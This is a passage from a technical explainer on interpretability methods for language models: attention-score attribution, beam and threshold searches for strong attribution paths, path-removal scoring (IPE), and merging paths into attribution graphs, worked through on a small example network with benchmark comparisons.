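The researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. An edge between distant layers can run through any chain of the heads between them, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge between tokens then passes through just one layer of heads, and its attention part is a sum with one term per head. However, the edges again pass through MLP layers, which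 makes attributions through those layers nonlinear, the problem transcoders were meant to avoid. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried left too much of the graph in error nodes.

For the "Sally" prompt, the largest pairs suggested that the important heads attend to a token partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in the computation of these heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

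A model's answer can depend heavily on the attention pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced each answer back to features on the word "banana". These features varied somewhat between the two prompts, but the variation didn't explain the different answers. The prompts also differed in which heads carried the information. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. A yellow feature paired with a banana feature raised the attention scores of the matching heads and lowered those of the clashing heads, and a red feature did the reverse. Strengthening one red feature and weakening one yellow feature in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

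The same heads behaved similarly on “18+5=23” and “18+6=23”. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either the banana case or the arithmetic case that the model first works out the correct answer and then compares it with the one in the question. An attribution graph with frozen attention could not have revealed the mechanism they did find, because that mechanism depends on which heads attend.

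Other explanations were less complete. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the method showed that certain heads attend to an option's tokens when "correct answer" features are active there. Moving those features to a wrong option changed the model's choice. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't determine how the model computed that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

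### From scores to weights

A score's largest term may have no effect on where a head attends. Suppose a head gives two tokens the scores 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If another pair of features adds 3 to both scores, they become 5 and 3. That pair now contributes the largest term in each score, but the weights stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every token, including the negative terms, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why a head didn't attend elsewhere.

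In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) account for competition between tokens by comparing a token's score with the average score of the other tokens, so a term that raises all scores equally cancels. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the few directions those components write in, without which the head would not have attended to the token. This comes closer to explaining the attention weight than a list of the terms in one score does.

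Feature pairs can also be studied without a prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses each head's weights to score every pair of SAE features in the preceding layer. Since these raw scores can't show which token would receive the most attention, the paper adds two measures that apply after the softmax. The first finds features that concentrate attention on a few others, and the second finds features that draw attention from many.

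None of these methods guarantees that the known features account for most of an attention score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies the parts of the query space that carry particular features, such as the semantic category of a word. Because the score is linear in the query, each part contributes a definite share of it, and the rest is unexplained.

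*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with a larger number of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers combined these with transcoders on a two-layer model and used pairs of features to explain the attention scores. They recovered a circuit for induction, which repeats an earlier pattern, such as “Sally” after “Aunt”, but the model was too limited for them to find much else.

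Another option is to retrain the model to make its attention patterns sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does. After retraining, it took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer pairs of tokens than in the ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution on an average edge in the graph. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of an edge that took more than forty in the original model. This doesn't explain why those heads attend where they do, but it leaves far fewer attention scores to analyze.

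## Searching backward for the strongest paths

The worked example has six paths from the target back to the embedding, few enough to list by hand, but a real model has far too many. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. If we treat each MLP as one unit and stay at a single token position, a path has 13 options at each attention sublayer (one of the heads, or none) and two at each MLP. Over 12 layers, that makes (13 × 2)^12, or about 10^17 paths.

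Splitting the MLPs into features raises the number of paths further. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses transcoders for GPT-2 small that have between 20 and 95 active features per layer on an average token, which brings the count to about 10^35. Heads can also read from earlier tokens, so a longer prompt adds more paths. A researcher who wants a readable list has to find the strongest paths without scoring them all.

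### The greedy algorithm

Dunefsky and colleagues use a search with two settings, the beam width N and the number of rounds L. It stores each path as a list, and each entry holds a propagated feature vector, a layer, a token position and an attribution. The search starts with one path, which contains only the target.

1. Run the model once on the prompt and store all its activations.
2. Take the last entry of each current path and use its feature vector to score everything that could have contributed to it. The candidates are every transcoder feature in an earlier layer at the same token, every earlier attention head paired with every token it could have read from, and the token embedding.
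3. For each path, keep the N candidates with the highest attributions, and append each of them to its own copy of the path.
4. Pool the extended paths and keep the N whose newest entries have the highest attributions.
5. Add these N paths to the output and make them the current paths.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the search has run for L rounds.

This procedure is a beam search. The scores in step 2 come from the attribution formulas for features and heads. When a path passes through a head that read from an earlier token, it continues at that token. A path ends when it reaches the embedding.

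Step 3 saves memory without changing the result, because an extension outside the top N for its own path can't be in the top N overall. The search scores candidates for one path in the first round and for at most N paths in each later round, so the work grows roughly in proportion to N × L, while the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth.

The output includes partial paths of every length. If the search finds the path T, B, A, it has also stored T, B, whose attribution already includes that of the longer path. Adding up the listed attributions would therefore count some of them twice.

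As printed, the algorithm ranks candidates by signed value. A component that strongly suppresses the target has a large negative attribution, so it ranks last, and the search keeps it only if fewer than N candidates rank above it. Ranking by absolute value would keep it.

Dunefsky and colleagues note that the printed version of their algorithm is less efficient than their code and leaves out the LayerNorm scales. The printed version also doesn't score learned biases, although the attributions add up only if biases count as sources. It also leaves out heads in the current feature's own layer, even though they write to the residual stream before that layer's MLP reads it. The code presumably includes these heads, since one of the team's case studies follows a path from a layer-8 feature through a layer-8 head.

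One dominant feature can crowd out the others. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a layer-8 feature responds to without looking at the text that activated it. The same semicolon feature ranked highest for two prompts in a row. They already understood it, so they removed every path through it, which revealed features for an open parenthesis and for years in the early 1980s. They concluded, correctly, that the target responds to semicolons in citations. The search found no comma feature, although many of these citations have a comma before the year. The comma makes little difference to the target, whose activation was 12.5 with it and 12.1 without it.

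### The search on the small network

With N = 2 and L = 3, the search on the worked example goes as follows:

| Round | Candidates and their attributions | Paths kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B 4, C 3, A 1, E 1 | T, B and T, C |
| 2 | A through B 3, E through B 1, A through C 3, E through C 0 | T, B, A and T, C, A |
| 3 | E through B and A 3, E through C and A 3 | T, B, A, E and T, C, A, E |

The output contains six paths. Two reach the embedding and together account for 6 of the target's 9. The search discarded the three other complete paths with a non-zero contribution, which are worth 1 each.

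Feature A contributes only 1 to T directly, so the search drops the path T, A in the first round. But A also contributes to T through B and through C, and its three paths add up to 7, more than any other feature's total. The second round reaches A again through B and C and recovers 6 of the 7, so a search that stopped after one round would have missed A.

### Where greedy pruning fails

The attribution of a partial path is the sum of the contributions of all complete paths that begin with it. A high total doesn't mean that any single one of those paths is strong. Suppose N is 1 and the target has two contributors. One contributes 5, with 0.5 coming from each of ten sources. The other contributes 4, all from one source. The search keeps the first contributor, continues to a path that contributes 0.5, and never finds the path that contributes 4.

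Here a beam width of 2 would be enough. But if ten contributors were each worth 5 and split up in the same way, the search would need a beam width of 11.

The opposite problem arises when many weak paths run through one component. Suppose twenty features each contribute 0.5 to the target, and all twenty get their activation from one earlier feature, G. Then G accounts for 10, but no path through it is worth more than 0.5. If the target also has a few contributors worth 1 each, a narrow beam fills up with those and never reaches G. In the worked example, the search found A because two of the paths through it were strong on their own.

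Negative contributions cause a worse failure. Suppose a feature has an attribution of 1, made up of +10 from one source and −9 from another. Another contributor with an attribution of 2 would rank above it, so with N = 1 the search would lose the path that contributes +10. Ranking by absolute value doesn't help, because the feature's attribution is still 1.

Such cancellation happens in real models. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature raises its activation and a closing-bracket feature lowers it. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the opening-bracket feature contributes 103% of the activation at the 2, and 314% at the 3, just after the inner bracket closes. A search that traced a later target back to this feature at the 3 would give it a score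 less than a third of what the opening-bracket feature contributes through it.

### What a fixed threshold guarantees

A search can keep every partial path whose attribution exceeds a threshold τ, instead of keeping a fixed number of paths. If no complete path has a negative contribution, this search finds every complete path that contributes more than τ.

To see why, take a complete path that contributes more than τ. The attribution of any prefix of this path is the sum of the contributions of all complete paths that begin with that prefix, including this one. None of the other contributions is negative, so the sum is at least as large as this path's contribution and therefore exceeds τ. The search therefore never drops the path. This argument requires that attributions add up exactly, with biases and transcoder errors counted as sources, and that the search continue until the paths end.

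The amount of computation also stays manageable. Two different prefixes of the same length share no complete path, so the attributions of all prefixes of a given length add up to at most the target's value V. Fewer than V/τ of these attributions can therefore exceed τ.

If no contributions are negative, fewer than N prefixes of any given length can be worth more than V/N, so the top N always include them. With a large enough L, the beam search is therefore guaranteed to find every complete path worth more than V/N. In the worked example, V = 9 and N = 2, so the guarantee covers only paths worth more than 4.5, though the search also found two worth 3. A beam width of 10 would guarantee finding all five paths.

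Both guarantees fail when attributions have mixed signs. With a threshold of 2, the feature that receives +10 and −9 scores 1, so the search drops it along with the path whose attribution is 10. The limit on the number of prefixes fails too, because large positive and negative attributions can cancel in the total. Transcoder features often have negative attributions, so in practice neither kind of search has a guarantee.

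### Removing one path at a time

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, combine a backward threshold search with a different score. IPE stands for Isolating Path Effects. It measures how the model's output changes when one complete path disappears and everything else stays in place. For a path that starts at the embedding a and runs through the components b and c to the logits:

change from a = −f_a(x_a)

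change from b = f_b(x_b + change from a) − f_b(x_b)

change from c = f_c(x_c + change from b) − f_c(x_c)

Here x is a component's input on the prompt and f is the function it computes. The method adds the last change to the final residual stream and recalculates the logits. Only the components on the path need to run again. A second version replaces the path's message with the one from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different correct answer. The first change then becomes f_a(x'_a) − f_a(x_a), where x' is the input on the counterfactual prompt.

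On the path T, B, A, E of the worked example, removing E's message switches A off for this path and changes B's input from (2, 2) to (1, 0). B's activation falls from 4 to 1 and the target falls by 3, which equals the path's attribution. As with ablation, the drop in the target can differ from the attribution when a removal pushes a feature below its threshold. IPE uses the components' real nonlinear functions, so it needs no transcoders, but the effects of removing different paths may not add up to the target's value.

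The search starts at the logits and extends every partial path that scores at or above the threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path contributes at most as much as its prefix, observing that longer paths tend to have less influence. This has been proven for attributions with no negative contributions, but the proof doesn't cover removal effects.

They also considered searching forward from the embedding, which would let them reuse each message when they extend a path. But a forward path that hasn't reached the output has no effect to measure, and computing all its later effects takes a full run of the model. Gradient estimates of those effects were poor in the early layers, where a forward search makes its first decisions. In limited tests, keeping the best K extensions at each depth worked about as well as using a threshold.

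#### Results on a known circuit

Brunello and colleagues first tested IPE on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to continue a sentence such as “When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to” with “Mary”. Wang and colleagues had already identified a circuit of 26 attention heads by hand that GPT-2 small uses for this task. IPE recovered 97.5% of the circuit's nodes and 47.6% of its edges.

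Those figures measure only how much of the known circuit the search found, not how much it included from outside that circuit. A graph with every head in the model would recover 100% of the nodes. The known circuit also contains heads that lower the logit of the correct name. In one set of comparisons, Brunello and colleagues kept only paths that raise this logit and left these negative heads out of the reference circuit.

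#### Results on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, doesn't need a known circuit. It keeps the components in a proposed circuit and gives all the others the values they have on a counterfactual prompt. Let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. The circuit's score is then:

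faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this benchmark. For each task and model, the competition scored nine circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model's components. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, and the metric rewards circuits that favour the correct answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. It rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and its best value is 0.

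Brunello and colleagues compare IPE with many other methods, including EAP-IG, which uses gradients to score each edge separately. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CPR / CMD | IOI, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD | MCQA, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
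| IPE, path removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual path | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

On GPT-2 small, the counterfactual version is among the best methods. Of the methods Arad and colleagues list, three have a higher CPR, up to 2.43, and none has a lower CMD. A CPR above 1 means the circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because they leave out components that work against it. The CPR and CMD scores can't come from the same circuits, since a curve with an average height of 2.24 can't differ from 1 by only 0.02 on average.

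On Qwen-2.5, IPE does only a little better than chance. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges. This model has more layers and therefore many more paths, and the search keeps evaluating the same edges as parts of different paths. With a lower threshold, the search would find more edges, but they report that the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls. They consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. The benchmark converts paths into edge scores, so a method can also lose accuracy in that step.

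These scores are weak evidence of how well the 2024 algorithm works, because the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs rather than transcoder features. But they show that a search can perform well on a 12-layer model and fail on a deeper one.

Paths that are individually important may also not be enough together to produce the behaviour. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) checks this after a similar greedy search. Starting from the output positions, the search blocks one attention connection between two token positions at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. When it keeps a source position, it then searches for that position's sources. Finally, the researchers block every eligible connection that the search didn't keep and measure accuracy again. They describe the result as a sufficient circuit, but not as the smallest or only one.

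### Pruning nodes during a backward pass

Some methods avoid the huge number of paths by scoring nodes instead. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses hierarchical attribution, which scores each feature by input times gradient, summed over every route from the feature to the target. The method works from the last layer to the first. When a feature's score falls below a threshold τ, it sets that feature's gradient to zero, so routes through the feature don't count toward the scores of earlier features. This takes one forward and one backward pass.

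In the worked example with τ = 3.5, the search keeps B, which scores 4, and removes C, which scores 3. A loses its route through C, so its score falls from 7 to 4, which is still above the threshold. E scores 6, which is also the value T would have without C. The two match because the scores of the remaining sources add up to the target's value in the pruned graph, as long as the remaining features stay active. If a researcher ran the full backward pass first and removed C afterward, A and E would keep their scores of 7 and 9, which include 3 from the removed route.

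The researchers compared both versions on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds. Pruning during the backward pass consistently recovered more of the logit for the same number of remaining nodes.

Hierarchical attribution can still remove an important feature if it acts through many weak routes. With τ = 4.5, it removes both B and C. A's score then drops to 1, so it removes A and then E, leaving nothing to explain the target. Pruning afterward would have kept A and E. Because τ is positive, the method also removes every feature with a negative score, so the pruned graph can give the target a higher value than the model does.

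On the IOI task, the search led to much the same heads as the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. But it also showed that these heads use different features depending on the order of the names, which the heads alone didn't reveal. When the sentence begins “When John and Mary”, the model finds “Mary” through a feature for a name that follows “and”. When it begins “When Mary and John”, the same heads rely on a feature that marks a likely main topic of the text.

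### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also work backward with a threshold, but they score each edge without reference to the target. Their nodes are the residual stream vectors at each token before and after each sublayer. A vector y is the sum of the vectors that flow into it, and each incoming vector z gets a score for its closeness to y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

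The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its vector's proximity divided by the total proximity of all the incoming vectors. The search starts at the top of the final stream, keeps every edge whose importance exceeds τ, and continues from the nodes it reaches.

Suppose (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to y = (3, 1). Their proximities are 3 and 1, so their importances are 0.75 and 0.25. But if the target depends only on the second coordinate, its whole value comes from (0, 1). An attribution would show this, while the importance score is higher for (3, 0). The scores also aren't multiplied along a path, so a chain of ten edges with an importance of 0.1 each passes the threshold of 0.04 that Ferrando and Voita use in one example, even though the product of the ten scores is 10^−10.

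Clipping at zero prevents negative scores but doesn't solve the problem of cancellation. In one dimension, if +10 and −9 add up to 1, both have a proximity of zero, because each is farther from 1 than zero is.

The method's main advantage is speed. It took 5 seconds on 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, which tests edges by replacing their values and rerunning the model. The routes in GPT-2 small included most of the heads from the known circuit, along with several heads that are active on almost any text. Ferrando and Voita removed these extra heads by comparing the routes with those for sentences that contain three different names.

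The choice of comparison sentence affects which heads appear important. For prompts that call for a later year, such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", earlier work had used start years ending in 01 for comparison. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for those sentences too, since the model still has to avoid predicting 00. When they used start years ending in 00, the heads that compare years became less important.

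Brunello and colleagues report benchmark results in which information flow routes have a CPR of 0.58 and a CMD of 0.42 on IOI in GPT-2 small, and a CPR of 0.31 and a CMD of 0.69 in Qwen-2.5. Both results are better than chance but worse than IPE with the path removed. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep do best on this part of the benchmark.

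### Finding the strongest path exactly

The failures of greedy search aren't inevitable. When every node holds a single number, a path's contribution is a plain product, so the strongest path to a node must begin with the strongest path to one of the nodes that feed it. For each node v we can calculate:

best(v) = largest value of best(u) × |weight from u to v|, over all nodes u that feed v

In the worked example, best(E) is 1 and best(A) is 2. B can be reached from E, which gives 1, or through A, which gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, so best(B) is 3. Best(C) is 2. The paths to T give 1 from E, 1 through A, 3 through B and 3 through C, so the strongest are worth 3. The search takes one multiplication per edge, however many paths there are. It also finds the path worth 4 that greedy search missed with N = 1, and the path worth 10 that the −9 had hidden.

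Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use this kind of search for networks that process graphs such as molecules. They take absolute values because the shortcut fails with signed numbers, where multiplying a strongly negative path by a negative weight can make it strongly positive. To find the second-strongest path, they group the other paths by where they first diverge from the strongest one, then search each group. They repeat this until they have enough positive paths, and prove that the result is exact.

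*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the strongest paths become the longest paths in a graph without loops, which known algorithms can find efficiently. This works for one input at a time. When a path's score is summed over many inputs, it is no longer a single product, and no efficient method works in every case. For such scores, the researchers calculate an upper limit on the score of any complete path that extends a given partial path, and always extend the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path scores at least as high as every remaining limit, no unexplored path can be stronger. Greedy search ranks partial paths by their attribution, which is a safe upper limit only if no contributions are negative.

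Xiong and colleagues say that their approach applies to any feed-forward network, and it carries over to transcoder features because each feature has a single activation. With the transcoders for GPT-2 small described earlier, about 860 features are active on an average token. That makes about 340,000 pairs of features from different layers, which a computer can handle easily.

Attention heads are harder, because a head passes on a whole vector. When a path runs through several heads in a row, the effect of each head depends on the vector that arrives, so the path's strength isn't a product of one number per step. Xiong and colleagues have the same difficulty when they treat a group of neurons as one node, and they use an approximation that averages over neurons, without a guarantee. It was accurate for most of the attribution rules they tested, but not for the rule that circuit tracing uses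 for features, which divides a unit's score among its inputs according to their shares of its pre-activation.

One way around this is to add up all the routes through heads between two features and treat the total as a single edge, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do. The exact search then works, but the paths no longer show which heads they use. Another way is to put an SAE on the output of every attention sublayer, as *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* does, so that every node is a single feature and each edge crosses at most one layer of heads.

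Even an exact search ranks paths individually, so it would overlook feature G, which contributes 10 to the target through twenty paths worth 0.5 each. G's importance becomes clear only when the contributions of its paths are added together.

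## Merging the paths into one graph

The search on the worked example stored six paths:

| Path | Attribution of its last node |
|---|---|
| T, B | 4 |
| T, C | 3 |
| T, B, A | 3 |
| T, C, A | 3 |
| T, B, A, E | 3 |
| T, C, A, E | 3 |

Even for a network this small, the list is awkward to read. Half of the paths begin with T, B, so B's contribution of 4 is split across three lines. A appears on four lines, none of which gives its total.

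Lists from real models overlap in the same way. When Dunefsky and colleagues traced the layer-8 feature for semicolons in citations, two layer-0 semicolon features and a layer-6 feature contributed strongly. Of all the layer-0 features, the same two also had the largest weights to the layer-6 feature, so each probably reached the target by at least two routes. A reader of the list would have to notice this and add the routes together.

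Merging the paths sums their attributions. In the merged graph, each component appears once per token position, with one score for the node and one for each edge.

### Counting each prefix once

The 2024 paper gives the merging rule as Algorithm 2. The algorithm works on path prefixes, which are the first parts of a path, starting at the target. For example, the path (T, B, A) has the prefixes (T), (T, B) and (T, B, A). The algorithm starts with a score of zero for every node and edge and an empty record of prefixes.

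1. Take a path from the list and go through its prefixes, from the shortest to the longest.
2. If a prefix is already in the record, skip it.
3. Otherwise, enter it in the record and add the attribution of its last node to that node's score.
4. Add the same attribution to the edge between the last two nodes of the prefix. The prefix T has only one node, so it has no edge.

In the worked example, the path T, B adds 9 to T, then 4 to B and to the edge from B to T. The path T, C adds 3 to C and to the edge from C to T, but nothing to T, because the prefix T is already in the record. The path T, B, A adds 3 to A, and T, C, A adds another 3. The last two paths each add 3 to E and to the edge from E to A.

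Without the record, the algorithm would add a node's attribution again for every path that contains it:

| Node | Score if every appearance counts | Score from Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 3 |
| A | 12 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 6 |

B can't contribute 12 to a target whose value is 9. T itself begins all six paths, so it would get a score of 54.

In an April 2024 forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues had described a simpler rule, which adds up a node's attribution over every path in which it appears. Taken literally, this rule gives B a score of 12. Removing the partial paths first wouldn't always prevent double counting. The complete paths T, B, A, E and T, B, E both contain B, so the rule would still count B's attribution of 4 twice.

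Algorithm 2 counts B's score once because B's three appearances all come from the prefix T, B and repeat the same quantity. It adds two scores for A because the prefixes T, B, A and T, C, A give separate quantities, A's contribution through B and its contribution through C. If the algorithm skipped any node it had already seen, rather than only prefixes it had already seen, A would score 3 instead of 6.

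Adding the attributions of different prefixes that end at the same node never counts a path's contribution twice. A prefix's attribution is the sum of the contributions of all complete paths that begin with it. Two different prefixes could share a complete path only if one extended the other. That path would then visit their common last node twice, which is impossible because every step goes to an earlier component.

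### Merging every path

The search dropped the weaker paths, so its graph is missing some of A's and E's contributions. If we merge all prefixes of all five complete paths, A gains 1 from (T, A), for a total of 7. E gains 1 each from (T, E), (T, A, E) and (T, B, E), for a total of 9. B and C stay at 4 and 3.

A's total of 7 matches the effect of ablating it, and E, as the only source in the network, accounts for all of T.

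However, the scores of different nodes overlap. The scores of the four nodes other than T add up to 23, more than the target's 9, because 6 of A's 7 also count toward B and C, and all 9 count toward E. A is involved in 7 of the target's 9, but we can't add A's and B's scores and say that together they are responsible for 11.

In this complete graph, the edges into each node add up to the node's score:

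| Node | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| T | E 1, A 1, B 4, C 3 | 9 |
| B | E 1, A 3 | 4 |
| C | A 3 | 3 |
| A | E 7 | 7 |

This follows from the rule that a node's attribution equals the sum of the attributions of everything that feeds it. The rule holds for each prefix separately, so it also holds for the sum over all prefixes that end at the same node.

The edges out of a node also add up to its score, but this is true even when the merged graph is incomplete, because each new prefix adds the same number to its last node and its last edge. Only a check of the incoming edges can detect that the search missed something. In the graph from the six stored paths, the edges into T add up to 7, which is 2 less than T's score, and those into B add up to 3, which is 1 less than B's score. Error nodes record these gaps.

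A gap can appear even when a node's inputs are known. Suppose the search had dropped the path T, C, A, E in the last round. A would still have a score of 6, but the edge from E to A would be only 3, so half of A's score would seem unexplained. But the search had already found, on the other path, that all of A's activation came from E. We can reuse that result only if a node's inputs contribute in the same proportions on every path through it.

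### Why features merge cleanly and heads don't

For a transcoder feature, the proportions are always the same. Let f' be the vector that reaches feature i on some path. The feature's attribution is z_i × (f' · f_dec(i)), and the vector it passes back is (f' · f_dec(i)) f_enc(i). An earlier component that added y to the stream therefore has this share of the feature's attribution:

share of y = (f' · f_dec(i)) (f_enc(i) · y) / (z_i × (f' · f_dec(i))) = (f_enc(i) · y) / z_i

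The vector f' cancels out, so the share depends only on the feature's inputs, not on what the path passes through after the feature. In the worked example, for any target, B gets three quarters of its activation from A and one quarter from E.

An attention head passes back the vector attention weight × W_OVᵀ f'. Here, the share of a component that wrote y at the source token is:

share of y = (f' · W_OV y) / (f' · W_OV x_s)

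The attention weight cancels, but the share still depends on f', the later feature the path came from, because a head moves a whole vector and different later features read different parts of it.

The head H from the earlier calculation turns (p, q) into (2q, p) and has an attention weight of 0.5. Suppose feature P writes (3, 0) at the source token and feature Q writes (0, 1). H then reads (3, 1) and writes (1, 1.5) at the destination. There, feature R reads the first coordinate and has activation 1, while feature S reads the second and has activation 1.5. The target T reads a third coordinate, to which only R and S write, with weights of 1 and 2, so T is 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.

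All of R's activation came from Q, and all of S's came from P. But the merged graph has only one node for the head, with a score of 4, incoming edges of 3 from P and 1 from Q, and outgoing edges of 1 to R and 3 to S. A reader who assumes that the head's inputs contribute in the same proportions to everything it feeds would get all four paths wrong:

| Path | Actual contribution | Contribution inferred from the merged graph |
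|---|---|---|
| T, R, H, P | 0 | 0.75 |
| T, R, H, Q | 1 | 0.25 |
| T, S, H, P | 3 | 2.25 |
| T, S, H, Q | 0 | 0.75 |

Every score in the merged graph is correct, but a researcher who follows a chain of edges through the head could wrongly conclude that P affects R. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to go back to the list of paths, which still shows whether any path runs from P to R.

The inference works with features alone. In the complete graph of the worked example, B accounts for 4/9 of T, A for 3/4 of B, and E for all of A. The path T, B, A, E should therefore contribute 9 × 4/9 × 3/4 × 1 = 3, which is correct. The same calculation is also correct for the other four paths.

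Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up all the routes between two features in a single edge, so heads aren't nodes in their graphs:

weight from s to t = sum over routes r of f_enc(t) · (M_r f_dec(s))

M_r is the product of one matrix for each layer on the route. If the route goes through a head in that layer, the matrix is the attention weight times W_OV. Otherwise it is the identity matrix. LayerNorm scales multiply the result as usual.

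In the one-head example, the edges from P then have weights of 0 to R and 1.5 to S, and the edges from Q have weights of 1 to R and 0 to S. Every remaining node holds a single number, so chains of edges are reliable again. But if two heads carry opposite contributions between the same features, only the difference remains.

The same problem can recur when researchers simplify a graph for publication. Ameisen and colleagues draw groups of similar features as single boxes in their diagrams. Like a head, a group holds more than one number. If one feature in a group carries information from P to R and another from Q to S, the diagram will appear to show a route from P to S.

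### Contributions that cancel

Merging can also hide a feature that acts in opposite directions. Suppose C in the worked example had the decoder vector (−1.5, 0), so that it lowered the target. T would then be 1 + 1 + 4 − 3 = 3. A would still contribute 3 through B but −3 through C, so its total would fall from 7 to 1.

A's net contribution of 1 is correct, and the edges from A to B and from A to C still show the two opposing effects. But the edge from E to A also falls to 1, because it sums the same three routes. A researcher who removed all edges weaker than 2 would keep both of A's strong outgoing edges but lose the edge that shows where A's activation came from.

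### Scoring edges by complete paths

Brunello and colleagues also had to turn paths into edge scores, because the benchmark they used to test IPE, their path-removal method, doesn't accept paths. They give each edge the score of the complete path it belongs to and add up the scores if several paths share an edge.

When the scores are attributions and the list includes every path, this gives the same edges as Algorithm 2, because a prefix's attribution is already the sum of the attributions of the complete paths that begin with it. In the worked example, the edge from B to T is on two paths, (T, B, E) and (T, B, A, E), which contribute 1 and 3, so it gets 4. The edge from E to A gets 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

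The complete-path rule and Algorithm 2 give different scores when the search is incomplete. If the search finds only the paths T, B, A, E and T, C, A, E, the complete-path rule gives the edge from B to T a score of 3, although B contributes 4. Algorithm 2 gives it 4, because it measures the prefix T, B before tracing where B's activation came from. Under the complete-path rule, each path adds the same number to every edge along it, so the total scores into and out of each intermediate node are always equal, and the graph doesn't show that B has another input.

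IPE's own scores measure the effects of removing paths rather than attributions, and adding them can count a contribution twice. The earlier feature receives 3 from each of two components and has a bias of −4, so its activation is 2. If its weight to the target is 1, removing the path through either component switches the feature off and lowers the target by 2. The edge from the feature to the target belongs to both paths, so it gets a score of 4, which is twice what the feature contributes.

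The conversion also loses some of the separation between paths that IPE was designed to provide. Brunello and colleagues object to scoring edges one at a time because each score includes the effects of every path through the edge. After the conversion, their own edges combine many paths too. Since the nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, which all pass on vectors, the graph can appear to contain strong routes that the search never found.

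### Subtracting indirect routes

Double counting can also occur within a single edge. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs instead of transcoders and places them on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. A feature in the residual stream can affect a feature in the next layer's residual stream directly, because the stream carries it forward, or indirectly, through the attention and MLP features in between. The graph already has edges for the indirect routes, so the direct edge shouldn't include them.

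Marks and colleagues choose a number m that depends on the model's output, such as the log probability of “are” minus that of “is”. They then estimate how m would change if a feature u took the value it has on a second prompt, for example “The teachers” in place of “The teacher”. For an edge from u to a later node d with no other nodes in between, they multiply three terms:

edge score = (gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (change in u)

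For edges from one layer's residual stream to the next, they replace the middle term with:

(gradient of d with respect to u) − sum over intermediate nodes k of (gradient of d with respect to k) × (gradient of k with respect to u)

In the worked example, the gradient of T with respect to A over all routes is 3.5. Subtracting 1.5 for the route through B and 1.5 for the route through C leaves 0.5, which is the direct weight from A to T.

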